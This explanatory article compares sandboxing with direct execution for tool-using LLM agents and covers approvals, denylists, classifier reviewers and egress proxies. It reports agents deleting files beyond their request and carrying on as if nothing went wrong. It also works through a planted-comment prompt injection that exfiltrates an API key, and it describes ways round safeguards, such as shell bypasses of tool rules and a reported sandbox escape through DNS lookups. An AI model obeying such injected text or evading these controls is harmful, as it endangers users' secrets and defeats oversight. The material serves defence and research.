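# Security architectures for LLM agents with tool access: sandboxing versus direct execution

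## What happens when a language model agent uses a tool?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, reads the result and continues until the task is complete. It acts through *tools*, which are commands and functions that can search the web, edit a file, run a program or send an email. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use tools to work on software projects, often on the developer's own computer.

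The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model. It sends the model text, carries out the model's tool calls and applies any checks. OpenAI describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* a single harness that supplies the loop and execution logic for every version of Codex. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability have come from changes to the software around the model rather than to the model itself. Security depends on that software even more directly, because the harness executes the tool calls.

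When the model outputs a command, the harness can run it directly or in a sandbox. Under *direct execution*, the command runs as an ordinary process with all the permissions of the account that runs the harness. A *sandbox* is an execution environment with limits on files, network access and system calls (a program's requests to the operating system). Something outside the sandboxed code, such as operating-system rules, a container or a virtual machine, enforces these limits.

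### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. The agent runs on the developer's laptop. A file in the home directory of that laptop contains an API key, a secret string that lets anyone who holds it use a paid online service at the developer's expense. The first tool call goes like this:

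1. The harness sends the model the developer's instruction together with a list of tools. Each entry gives a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the tool accepts.
2. The model replies with a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. Here it names the shell tool and supplies the command that runs the failing test.
3. The harness parses the reply and finds the code that belongs to that name. It may also apply a check at this point, by asking the developer or consulting a list of permitted commands.
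4. The harness starts a process. The operating system gives that process whatever files and network connections its account and environment allow.
5. The harness collects what the process printed and sends it to the model as text, along with the conversation so far.

The model reads the error message, asks to open the test file, proposes an edit and asks to run the test again. Each time the harness goes round the same steps, until the model replies without a tool call. (If something relevant changes between the check and the run, the result can be a time-of-check to time-of-use bug, or TOCTOU bug.)

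Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model receives the tool's schema and the result, but never the code that produces the result. Their exchange therefore doesn't determine where a command runs. A request to delete the folder `build` is the same text whether the harness carries it out on the user's laptop or in a disposable copy of the project.

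A single agent can also use tools that run in different places. Anthropic publishes ready-made schemas for running shell commands, editing files and controlling a browser, and has trained its Claude models on them, but the customer's application executes the calls. Web search and Anthropic's own code-execution tool run on Anthropic's servers instead, and the application usually receives only a record of what ran and what it returned.

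An agent's final message is a poor guide to what it did. OpenAI notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, while the final message may be a one-line notice that the job is finished.

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) express the sequence in symbols in *Bridging AI and Software Security*. The model works from a system prompt *S* (the operator's standing instructions), a user prompt *U* and a set of tools *T*. Its reasoning step *r*(*S*, *U*, *T*) yields a function *F*ₙ and parameters *F*ₚ. Running the function gives the output *O* = *F*ₙ(*F*ₚ), and the final response is *R* = ρ(*r*(*S*, *U*, *T*), *O*), where ρ is the step that incorporates the output into an answer. They count all seven quantities, *S*, *U*, *T*, *F*ₙ, *F*ₚ, *O* and *R*, as points where an attacker could interfere. The formula covers a single pass. In a working agent,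 the model also uses *O* from one call when choosing the next, so anyone who can influence a tool's output has some influence over later actions.

### Function calling and the Model Context Protocol

In *function calling*, the application sends tool definitions to the model through an API, the model picks a function, and the application runs it. The standard example in OpenAI's *Function calling* is a weather tool. When asked about Paris, the model returns a call with "Paris" as the location. The application's code then looks up the temperature and sends it to the model in a second request. The application's developer usually writes the function too, and it runs with the application's permissions unless the developer moves it elsewhere.

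The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open protocol through which an agent discovers and calls tools offered by separate server programs (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The application that contains the model is called the host, and it creates a client for each server that communicates only with that server. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification defines the message formats. The client requests a list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and schemas. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, which runs its own code and returns the result as content such as "Partly cloudy". For the model, this is much the same as function calling, but somebody else may have written the tool's code, and the agent's only information about the tool is that supplier's description.

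The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides a system into a host, clients and servers. A server can be a remote service or a process on the user's own computer. The design keeps servers from reading the whole conversation or seeing into one another, but it does not protect the user's disk.

With the local transport, stdio, the client starts the server as a subprocess and the two exchange text. Both may then run with equivalent privileges. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to confine a local server has to do so separately, for example by wrapping it in Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime.

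### Where a call runs, and who decides that it runs

People often conflate two design choices when they talk about a "safe" agent. The first is whether a tool call runs directly or in a sandbox. The second is whether the model alone, a person, or a *policy check* decides if the call runs. A policy check is a rule that software outside the model applies before the call goes ahead. The choices are independent, and every combination occurs.

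| | The model alone decides | A person or a policy check decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct execution** | A developer turns off every prompt and leaves the agent working on the laptop over lunch | The agent shows each command and waits for the developer's yes before running it on the laptop |
| **Sandbox** | An overnight job lets the agent run whatever it likes in a throwaway copy of the project with no network | The agent works in the same kind of throwaway copy, and a reviewer still has to approve each command |

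OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings for Codex. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. The strictest setting for unattended use lets the agent read files but never ask for further permissions. The least restrictive option, `--yolo` for short, removes both the sandbox and the approvals, and OpenAI does not recommend it.

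Claude Code clearly shows that requiring approval for a command and restricting what it can access are separate choices. Its sandbox has one mode in which sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt and another in which every command goes through the ordinary permission procedure. Anthropic states that the file and network restrictions are identical in both. Approving a command also does nothing to confine it. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, Claude Code by default asks before changing files or running most commands, but runs a few harmless ones automatically. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that without further restrictions, a command they have approved can access protected university data or authentication keys. Approval does not change the agent's *reach*, which is the files, credentials, machines and accounts it could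 affect if someone hijacked it or it made a mistake.

Real products don't fit the table exactly. By default, Codex works freely in the project folder and asks before editing files outside it or using the network, so who decides depends on where the action would take effect. Codex can also send these requests to a second agent instead of a person, and that agent looks for signs of data theft, credential probing and destructive actions. The second agent reviews only requests that would have needed approval anyway, so actions that stay inside the sandbox run without review.

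An agent may be sandboxed for some tools and not for others. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Its built-in tools for reading and editing files rely on permission rules instead, and when the agent controls the screen, it uses the user's actual desktop. MCP leaves both sandboxing and permissions open. Its specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but it does not require any particular way of involving the user.

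### Four sources of harm

In the example of the failing test, a stranger contributed a change to the repository some weeks earlier that added a comment to the test file. The comment instructs AI agents to send the API key in the home directory to a web address before repairing the test. When the model calls a tool to open the file, the harness returns the comment along with the code. If the model follows the instruction, its next tool call is a shell command that reads the key and uploads it. The harness parses that command the same way it parsed the command to run the test.

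In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, a file or a tool result. Gasmi and colleagues note that the attack gets past filters on what the user types because the hostile text arrives through a tool. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack that slips database commands into a form field, by sending commands and data separately, but models don't separate instructions from data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained that this is because a model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, in a warning ITPro reported in *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

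The NCSC therefore treats prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can fully remove. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, it advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. For the coding agent under direct execution, the attacker would then have a shell on the developer's laptop. This assumption puts an upper limit on the damage but doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, which varies with the model and the attack.

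Computer scientists have a name for a program in the agent's position. A *confused deputy*, in Schneider's definition in *Why MCP security is different*, is a privileged service that someone tricks into misusing its authority on an attacker's behalf. The stranger cannot read the developer's home directory. The agent can, quite legitimately, because it runs under the developer's account. An operating system that checks whether this account may read this file will correctly answer yes, and the key leaves anyway. (The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* applies the same term to a narrower problem, in which an attacker exploits a user's earlier login consent to obtain access through an MCP server.)

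A *trust boundary* is a line in a system where data or requests need checking because one side deserves less trust than the other. In the example, one boundary separates the developer's instruction from the text in the repository, and the model cannot be relied on to maintain it. Another separates the model's output from the laptop, and the harness controls what crosses it. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) argues for working on the second boundary because a perfectly well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing constrains its actions, and an attacker who has fooled a model gains nothing if the execution layer refuses the action. Refusing the right actions is difficult, however, because the harness has to block the theft while still allowing the work, and a repair job may itself need to read configuration files or download a package.

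A malicious tool supplier can attack a user without fooling the model. If the developer installs an MCP server advertised as a faster way to run tests, the server or the command that starts it may contain hostile code. One sample command in the Model Context Protocol's guidance installs a package and, in the same line, uploads the user's private SSH key, which can be used to log in to other machines. Approval prompts on later tool calls come too late to stop the upload. A repository can do similar harm through a flaw in the harness. Rashidi describes one such flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852, which let a malicious repository extract Anthropic API keys before the user had confirmed trusting it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65.

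A model can cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. While looking for the cause of the failure, it might copy the key into a test file, which the developer then publishes with the repair. It might also delete the wrong folder. A filter for hostile instructions would not prevent either mistake, because there are no hostile instructions to find, but limiting what the agent can read or write may still help.

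The remaining threat is a model that pursues something nobody asked for. The mild form is well documented. Rashidi's survey of 39 papers includes measurements of agents taking harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. An example would be rewriting a neighbouring file that looked untidy. The serious form would be a model that works towards an aim its user would reject, perhaps by using the API key to obtain computing power for itself. The 17.1% figure doesn't measure how common that is. Such a model would also be harder to stop than a mistake, because it could look for a way around a barrier that would usually make a mistaken command fail.

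## What is at risk when tools run with the user's own permissions?

A directly executed command can do whatever the developer could do by typing it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists some secrets usually found on a developer's machine: SSH keys, cloud credentials, access tokens in a project's `.env` configuration files, and API keys in environment variables. Environment variables are named values that a process normally passes to the processes it starts.

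The planted comment in the failing test asked for one API key. It could have asked for a good deal more:

| What the command inherits | What the planted comment could reach |
|---|---|
| Files the developer can read | SSH keys, cloud credentials, the source code of other projects, private documents |
| Files the developer can change | Unsaved work in the repository, backups on an attached disk, the start-up file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal |
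| Environment variables | Any token or password that the harness received when it started |
| Logged-in sessions | The company's repositories and cloud account, with the developer's rights and without a password |
| Network position | Internal servers that accept connections only from inside the company, and any internet address to which stolen data could go |

A change to the start-up file outlasts the session, so an attacker who gets one command through may not need the agent again. The agent's own configuration files carry the same risk because they can define hooks, commands that the harness runs at set moments. NVIDIA warns that hooks often run outside any sandbox.

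### Accidents and unrequested actions

Most of the reported damage didn't involve an attacker. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, covering 13 agent harnesses between February 2024 and March 2026. In 130 of the reports, the model did something the user had not meant, such as deleting files it was supposed to archive. The model followed planted instructions in 21 reports.

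Of the 290 reports, 207 described confirmed harm or a working attack. In those cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell what had happened, 42% involved harm outside the project folder, 40% involved some permanent loss, and in 68% the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. These percentages cover only cases that people noticed and chose to write up, mostly as GitHub issues, so they don't measure how often agents cause harm, and they probably undercount thefts that went unnoticed.

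Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless requests and counted the runs in which the agent went beyond the request. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, and a third, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the credentials for a live service. Three of the four agents tested deleted it. The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, with four agents and six models. The agents ran without a permission check.

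The 17.1% in Rashidi's survey comes from a smaller experiment in this work with 76 scenarios. Claude Code, running the Chinese model GLM-4.6, overstepped in 0.0% of them when the prompt spelled out what the user had agreed to, and in 17.1% when Qu and colleagues removed that statement. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. But Qu and colleagues picked those scenarios by hand. In the main benchmark, where four other features of each scenario also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

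The harness made a larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks, though its figures leave out runs that timed out. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up benchmark, reports a rate of 19.51% across four agents and five models. Because it adapts its scenarios to draw out this behaviour, the rate in everyday work may well be lower.

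### Asking the user

The simplest safeguard is to show the user each command and wait for approval, but users approve nearly every one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results are better evidence of carelessness than a high overall approval rate, since most commands are harmless and should be approved. A screening model blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

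This is the vendor's own study, published to justify a product change. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking yes. People did much better in a different setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Those asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

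Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, and there were only 18, seven of which were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many routine ones, all written as code. Their task is closer to a developer's usual work with a coding agent.

One might hope to save attention by letting people set rules in advance. Yan tested this too, with a group that chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which simply postponed the decision. When the prompts came, they approved 66.8% of the out-of-bounds actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that approved everything individually. (Yan added extra participants to the rule-writing group after the random assignment, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

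Even an attentive user may lack the information to decide whether to approve a command, because the text shown in the prompt may reveal very little about what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a project's setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Many users also turn off prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A "don't ask again" approval can stay in effect after the reason for granting it no longer applies.

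### Lists of forbidden and permitted commands

A *denylist* names commands that the harness must refuse, and an *allowlist* names commands that it may run without asking. Both usually match a command's text against a pattern, which is a weak guard because many commands can have the same effect, and a denylist that names only some of them leaves the others open. A single command's effects can also vary widely with its arguments and the files it uses.

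Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured the first problem using 1,709 denylists, with 13,332 rules in total, from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. Their tool, ShellSieve, uses a language model to propose ways that the programs on a standard Linux installation might read, write, create, delete or copy files, or change their permissions or ownership. It then runs each proposal in a sandbox to check whether it has the intended effect.

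Chen and Lin looked at denylists that blocked at least one command for a given operation and counted how many left another command for the same operation open. The share ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation. The true figures can only be higher, because a model won't list every command. Lists from well-known projects did somewhat better for some operations, but the problem appeared everywhere. Even the list built into Claude Code's screening mode omitted a standard utility.

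Denylists have gaps mainly because the people who write them overlook little-known commands and deliberately leave out versatile ones that developers need for ordinary work. Longer lists would help little. To block file reading completely, a denylist would need 217 more commands on average, including some of those versatile ones.

Chen and Lin use what a denylist already blocks to infer what its author intended, and they assume an attacker who has read the list and can dictate the agent's commands. Against that attacker, a denylist with a known gap provides very little protection. It may still provide some if the author only wanted to stop the agent from deleting files by accident, because a mistaken agent will often use the most common command. Even this protection is unreliable. In 77 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the shell provided a way around rules that applied to the harness's built-in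 tools. For example, an agent that was refused a file by the file-reading tool would read it through the shell.

An allowlist is safer in principle because it blocks anything its author forgot to list, but in practice people write broad ones. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. It considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent.

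Narrower entries have a related weakness. Developers want the agent to run the project's tests without asking, but a test command runs the project's own code, and in the example a stranger had contributed to that project. The harness cannot see or control what a process starts after the harness has launched it, so NVIDIA recommends enforcing the limits in the operating system.

The software that applies these checks can also be faulty. A flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio 2022, CVE-2025-53773, allowed command injection, so an attacker's input could run as a command. Rashidi confirmed its severity score of 7.8 out of 10 in the US National Vulnerability Database. Version 17.14.12 contains the fix. When a harness runs with the user's full permissions, a flaw of this kind can expose everything in the table above.

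### A second model as reviewer

Vendors have begun to let a model approve actions in place of the user. Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent read and edit files inside the project without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a separate model, the classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to allow a harmful action, or tool results, which may contain hostile instructions. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If the first decision is to block, the classifier reasons about the action in a second pass before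 making a final decision. When an action is blocked, the agent is told and usually tries another approach.

In the first tests Anthropic published, auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff. It let through about nine of the overeager actions from real sessions, or 17% of a sample of only 52. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic concedes that someone who already reviews every command carefully might be worse off with auto mode.

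Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got far worse results in an independent test of three products, reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. On 128 software-operations tasks, the reviewing models approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The Claude Code figure is based on 24 actions.

These numbers are partly explained by the benchmark's requests, which are deliberately vague about limits. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying that it should delete only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result, so the reviewer could not have known it. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the scope, the reviewers missed 8% to 26% of the same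 actions and blocked less legitimate work. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. Using stronger models as reviewers did not reliably help.

The 89% in Anthropic's experiment and the 46% that Claude Code's reviewer blocked here are compatible because the first figure covers clearly dangerous commands, while the second covers ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target, where the difficulty is knowing what the user wanted. Both figures provide little evidence about planted instructions. In a test of those that Anthropic commissioned, no attack succeeded against its models in auto mode. But attacks on the same models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch.

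### Judging effects instead of text

Like a denylist, a reviewing model that reads only commands can miss damage that depends on the project's files. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files and rebuilds the program. In one project it deletes only what the build can regenerate, but in another, with a different build file, it deletes the source code and its history.

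Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a reasonable request runs a project tool containing destructive code, and paired each with a harmless version that used the same request and command. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Auto mode, which they ran with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, reduced this only to 62.7%. Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in a container that it can roll back, then shows a reviewing model which files changed and which connections the command attempted. With Caper, harm fell to 7.8%, and only 1.0% of the harmless versions were blocked. The same reviewer without Caper's report blocked 61.8% of them. However, Caper needs a sandbox, and destructive code that detects the container could do nothing harmful until later.

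Zhong and colleagues propose YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the disk. The agent's changes go to a staging area, where the agent can inspect and undo the effects of each command, and nothing reaches the real files until the user commits it. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before an unforeseen access to a sensitive location. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in staging, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

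Staging protects files better than it protects secrets. On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, Wu and colleagues found harm in 21.2% of runs with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval step. They attribute the harm to credentials that had leaked before anyone reviewed the changes.

### When direct execution is reasonable

Direct execution requires no setup, and every compiler, test suite and login on the machine works as it does for the developer. Sandboxes often interfere with these tools. In 41 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the sandbox suited the work poorly, and in some of them it blocked builds, test suites or access to the graphics processor. Harnesses then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and users who see that offer often enough turn the sandbox off. Anthropic, which sells both arrangements, describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability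 needs configuring.

Direct execution can also be the more secure choice when the tool is narrow. Suppose a bank's support agent has a single tool, which returns the logged-in customer's balance. The application runs the function directly, with its own access to the bank's database. The model supplies no database query or file path, and no account number if the developer takes that from the login. A hijacked model can then obtain at most one balance through this tool, which the customer was entitled to see anyway. A general shell in a sandbox may expose much more if the sandbox contains source code or a working credential and has some route to the internet.

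Narrow tools are also easier to check. A file edit call contains the change itself, as Wu and colleagues note, whereas a shell command can run code that does not appear in its text. The harness can therefore apply an exact rule to each call to a narrow tool, such as permitting edits only in one folder.

This argument depends on how the developer writes the function and on what else the agent can use. If the balance function accepts any account number, a hijacked agent can look up strangers' balances. If the function inserts the model's text into a database query or a shell command, it is no longer narrow, and an attacker may be able to run commands through it. If the agent also has an unrestricted shell under the same account, the limits on the balance function protect very little, because the agent can reach the database through the shell.

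## How does a sandbox confine an agent, and what does it cost?

Most sandboxes enforce their limits on a shell in or around the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which opens files, starts processes and sends network traffic for every program. Rewording a command can get it past a denylist, but the command still needs the kernel to open the file. The limits also apply to every script and program the command starts.

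### Four kinds of isolation

Sandboxes differ in how much they share with the *host*, the machine they run on. The lightest kind restricts a single process and its children. On Linux, a process can use *Landlock* to give up access to all but certain folders and network ports, and *seccomp* to block some system calls. *Bubblewrap*, a small launcher, uses a kernel feature called *namespaces* to give a process its own view of the file system or the network. Apple's *Seatbelt* limits a process to the operations listed in a profile. In each case the host's kernel enforces the rules, and the process can still see any file the rules don't hide.

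A *container* starts a program in its own namespaces with its own set of files, called an image, and usually with limits on memory and processor time. The host's kernel still handles every system call, so one vulnerability in that kernel is enough for an escape, as Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*. Containers rely on much the same kernel features as bubblewrap, so the gain in security is smaller than people often assume. Their practical advantage is that they start with none of the user's files, and someone has to add whatever the agent may see. A developer who mounts the whole home directory loses that advantage.

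gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself, which leaves much less of the host's kernel open to attack. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in its claude.ai chat service.

A small virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate it from the host. *Firecracker* creates such machines with only a few simulated devices, so there is little host software to attack. *Kata Containers* puts containers inside lightweight virtual machines, so they no longer use the host's kernel.

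| Kind | What enforces the limit | What the sandbox still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions (Landlock, seccomp, bubblewrap, Seatbelt) | The host's kernel | The kernel, and every file the rules don't hide |
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel, and any folders someone mounts |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A separate program that handles system calls, backed by the host's kernel | A much smaller part of the kernel, and any mounted folders |
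| Small virtual machine (Firecracker, Kata) | The processor and the virtual machine software | The hardware, and any folders or channels the host opens |

The sandboxes in the lower rows of the table matter most against code that attacks the kernel itself. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox of the lightest kind but recommends small virtual machines where mutually hostile customers share a computer. The attack using the planted comment in the failing test doesn't need a kernel flaw, so any of the four kinds of sandbox can stop the theft with the right limits.

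A stronger sandbox also does not protect the files a user shares with the agent. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine with access to a folder the user chooses. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a compromised Claude could still damage anything in that folder. Cowork therefore lets the user mount a folder as read-only, or as writable but with deletion blocked.

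### One command in a well-built sandbox

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that runs each job in its own Firecracker virtual machine without a network card. All data enters and leaves through a few channels to a program on the host. Suppose the coding agent runs in this machine and has read the planted comment. It then runs a script that fetches the bug report from GitHub, installs a package and tries to upload the API key.

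The script first looks for the key and doesn't find it. The machine's system files come from a public image, and its copy of the project leaves out the `.git` folder, every Git-ignored file, and files that usually hold credentials, such as `.env` files and SSH keys. The developer's home directory isn't on the machine. The script can change the copied project freely, because its changes go to a separate writable disk.

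Next come the network requests. An *egress proxy* is a program that all outgoing traffic has to pass through, and here it runs on the host, where the agent cannot alter it. It handles the request for the package like this:

1. A forwarder in the virtual machine passes the request to the proxy. The machine has no other route out and cannot even look up a domain name, since a lookup can carry stolen data. (An OpenAI research agent got out of a training sandbox through such lookups in September 2026.)
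2. The proxy finds the package site on its allowlist and looks up the address itself. It refuses any address that belongs to the host, to a private network or to the cloud provider's metadata service, which can hand out credentials.
3. The proxy asks the *signer*, a separate program that applies a policy to the request and records its decision in a log that the agent cannot reach.
4. The proxy connects to the exact address it checked. Before it forwards anything, it confirms that the encrypted connection names the same site as the original request.

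Because the attacker's address is not on the allowlist, the proxy waits for approval before looking up the name, which might itself contain the stolen data. If the signer approves the connection, a person on the host has two minutes to approve it too. If nobody answers, the connection fails.

The request to GitHub needs a token. Inside the virtual machine, the variable for the token holds only a placeholder, the text `tkbox_GH_` followed by 32 random-looking characters. The script puts the placeholder in the request header where a token normally goes. The proxy detects it, checks that the request is going to the one GitHub address the developer has tied to this token, and substitutes the real value. If the script puts the placeholder in another header, the proxy blocks the request. If GitHub's reply contains the token, the proxy removes it.

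The proxy has to decrypt traffic to make this substitution, and by default it does so only for sites that have a credential attached. On other encrypted connections, it can read only the site's name. The placeholder could leak through those connections, but it would be useless to whoever received it. The design doesn't stop a hijacked agent from using the token at GitHub for anything the token permits, but it does stop the agent from taking the token and using it later from somewhere else.

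When the job ends, the agent's edits come back as a patch, which the host applies only after the signer has approved every file in it. Changes to sensitive files, such as those that control automated builds, need separate consent.

The system passed all 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks, which included refusing a connection to a metadata service and blocking an attempt to send the placeholder in the wrong header, so its parts work as designed in those cases. But nobody has yet published a test in which a capable agent tries to escape, and this first release omits the extra confinement Firecracker offers for the virtual machine software itself.

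Other systems use similar methods to keep credentials outside the sandbox. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a healthcare company's plan to place a second container beside each agent to hold the keys and add them to outgoing requests. An audit of the company's nine agents had found 12 credentials in one agent's shell start-up file, where any command could read them. Claude Code can also show commands a placeholder instead of the real credential, but only if the user configures it and turns on an experimental feature that decrypts traffic. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex uses a simpler method. It makes secrets available while a set-up script installs the project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts. This protects the secrets better than a placeholder does, but the agent can't use them in its work.

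### Why file limits and network limits need each other

A sandbox that limits only file writes or only network access is easy to get around. If commands can connect to any site, a hijacked agent can read an SSH key and send it away without changing any files. If commands can write to any file, the agent can add a line to the developer's shell start-up file, which will later run outside the sandbox with full network access.

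Claude Code shows why the second route matters. A user can switch off its file limits and keep its network limits, but Anthropic warns that a command could then edit Claude Code's settings and widen its access on the next run. With the file limits on, the sandbox blocks writes to those settings, to shell start-up files in the project folder and to Git's hooks, even if the user has made the folder that contains them writable. A project's configuration cannot turn the file limits off.

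The sandbox restricts reading less than writing. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, but can write only to the project and a few other folders. An agent following the planted comment could therefore read the API key, and only the network limit would keep the key on the laptop. Users can hide particular files, but Anthropic supplies no list of credentials to hide.

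Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar default for reading and a looser one for the network. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the agent can read files outside the project without asking, and its sandboxed commands can reach a long built-in list of sites. Most supply packages and programming tools, but the list also includes github.com and every address under googleapis.com. Anyone can rent storage from Google at such an address, so a planted comment could name a destination that the default list allows. This attack is inferred from the published settings, and nobody has reported one in this exact form. A user can prevent it either by restricting reads to the project, an option Cursor added in October 2026, or by replacing the built-in list.

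### The whole agent, its tools, or each tool separately

Developers also have to decide which parts of the agent to sandbox. Sandboxing the whole agent is the easiest option to reason about, because one boundary surrounds the harness, tools, MCP servers and hooks. Anthropic recommends this to Claude Code users who want every component confined, since hooks and local MCP servers otherwise run with the user's full access.

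Claude Cowork's first version worked this way too. According to Anthropic, the advantage was that no process outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. In ordinary Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether the limits apply to each command, and a persuasive injection or a tired user can cause it to run a command without the limits. This is easier because, by default, a user's rule allowing `curl` commands, which fetch and send data over the network, also approves rerunning such a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside.

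But putting the harness inside the sandbox puts its secrets there too. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. In Cowork, this arrangement also meant that whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude could not help the user find out why.

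Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits which files and sites that code can reach. This seems right for shell commands but is less clear for the product as a whole, because Anthropic moved local MCP servers onto the host at the same time. The servers had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and some needed to communicate with other programs on the computer. They now run like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to permit.

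When all the tools share a single sandbox, a problem in one can still spread to another. If the tool that reads web pages shares a sandbox with the one that reads email, a hostile page can get the agent to access the email. IsolateGPT, which Yuhao Wu, Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed in 2024, runs each third-party app in its own isolated environment and passes messages between apps through a trusted central component. This added less than 30% to the running time of most queries they tested.

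Sandlock applies the same idea to individual commands, giving each stage in a chain of commands its own limits on files, network and memory. In Wang and Zheng's example, the first stage reads a private data file and pipes the contents to a second stage that has no permission to open the file. For the failing test, a developer might let the package installation use the network but not private files, then run the tests without network access. Sandlock can also cut off the network mid-run, when the test program starts.

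The aim is to keep apart three things that are dangerous together: private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Sandlock can enforce such a separation but can't determine where it should go. It also doesn't inspect what passes between stages, so a hijacked first stage can pass hostile text to the next. All ten of Wang and Zheng's checks gave the intended result, but they covered simple cases, such as a connection to an unlisted site, and none involved an attacker trying to get around the restrictions.

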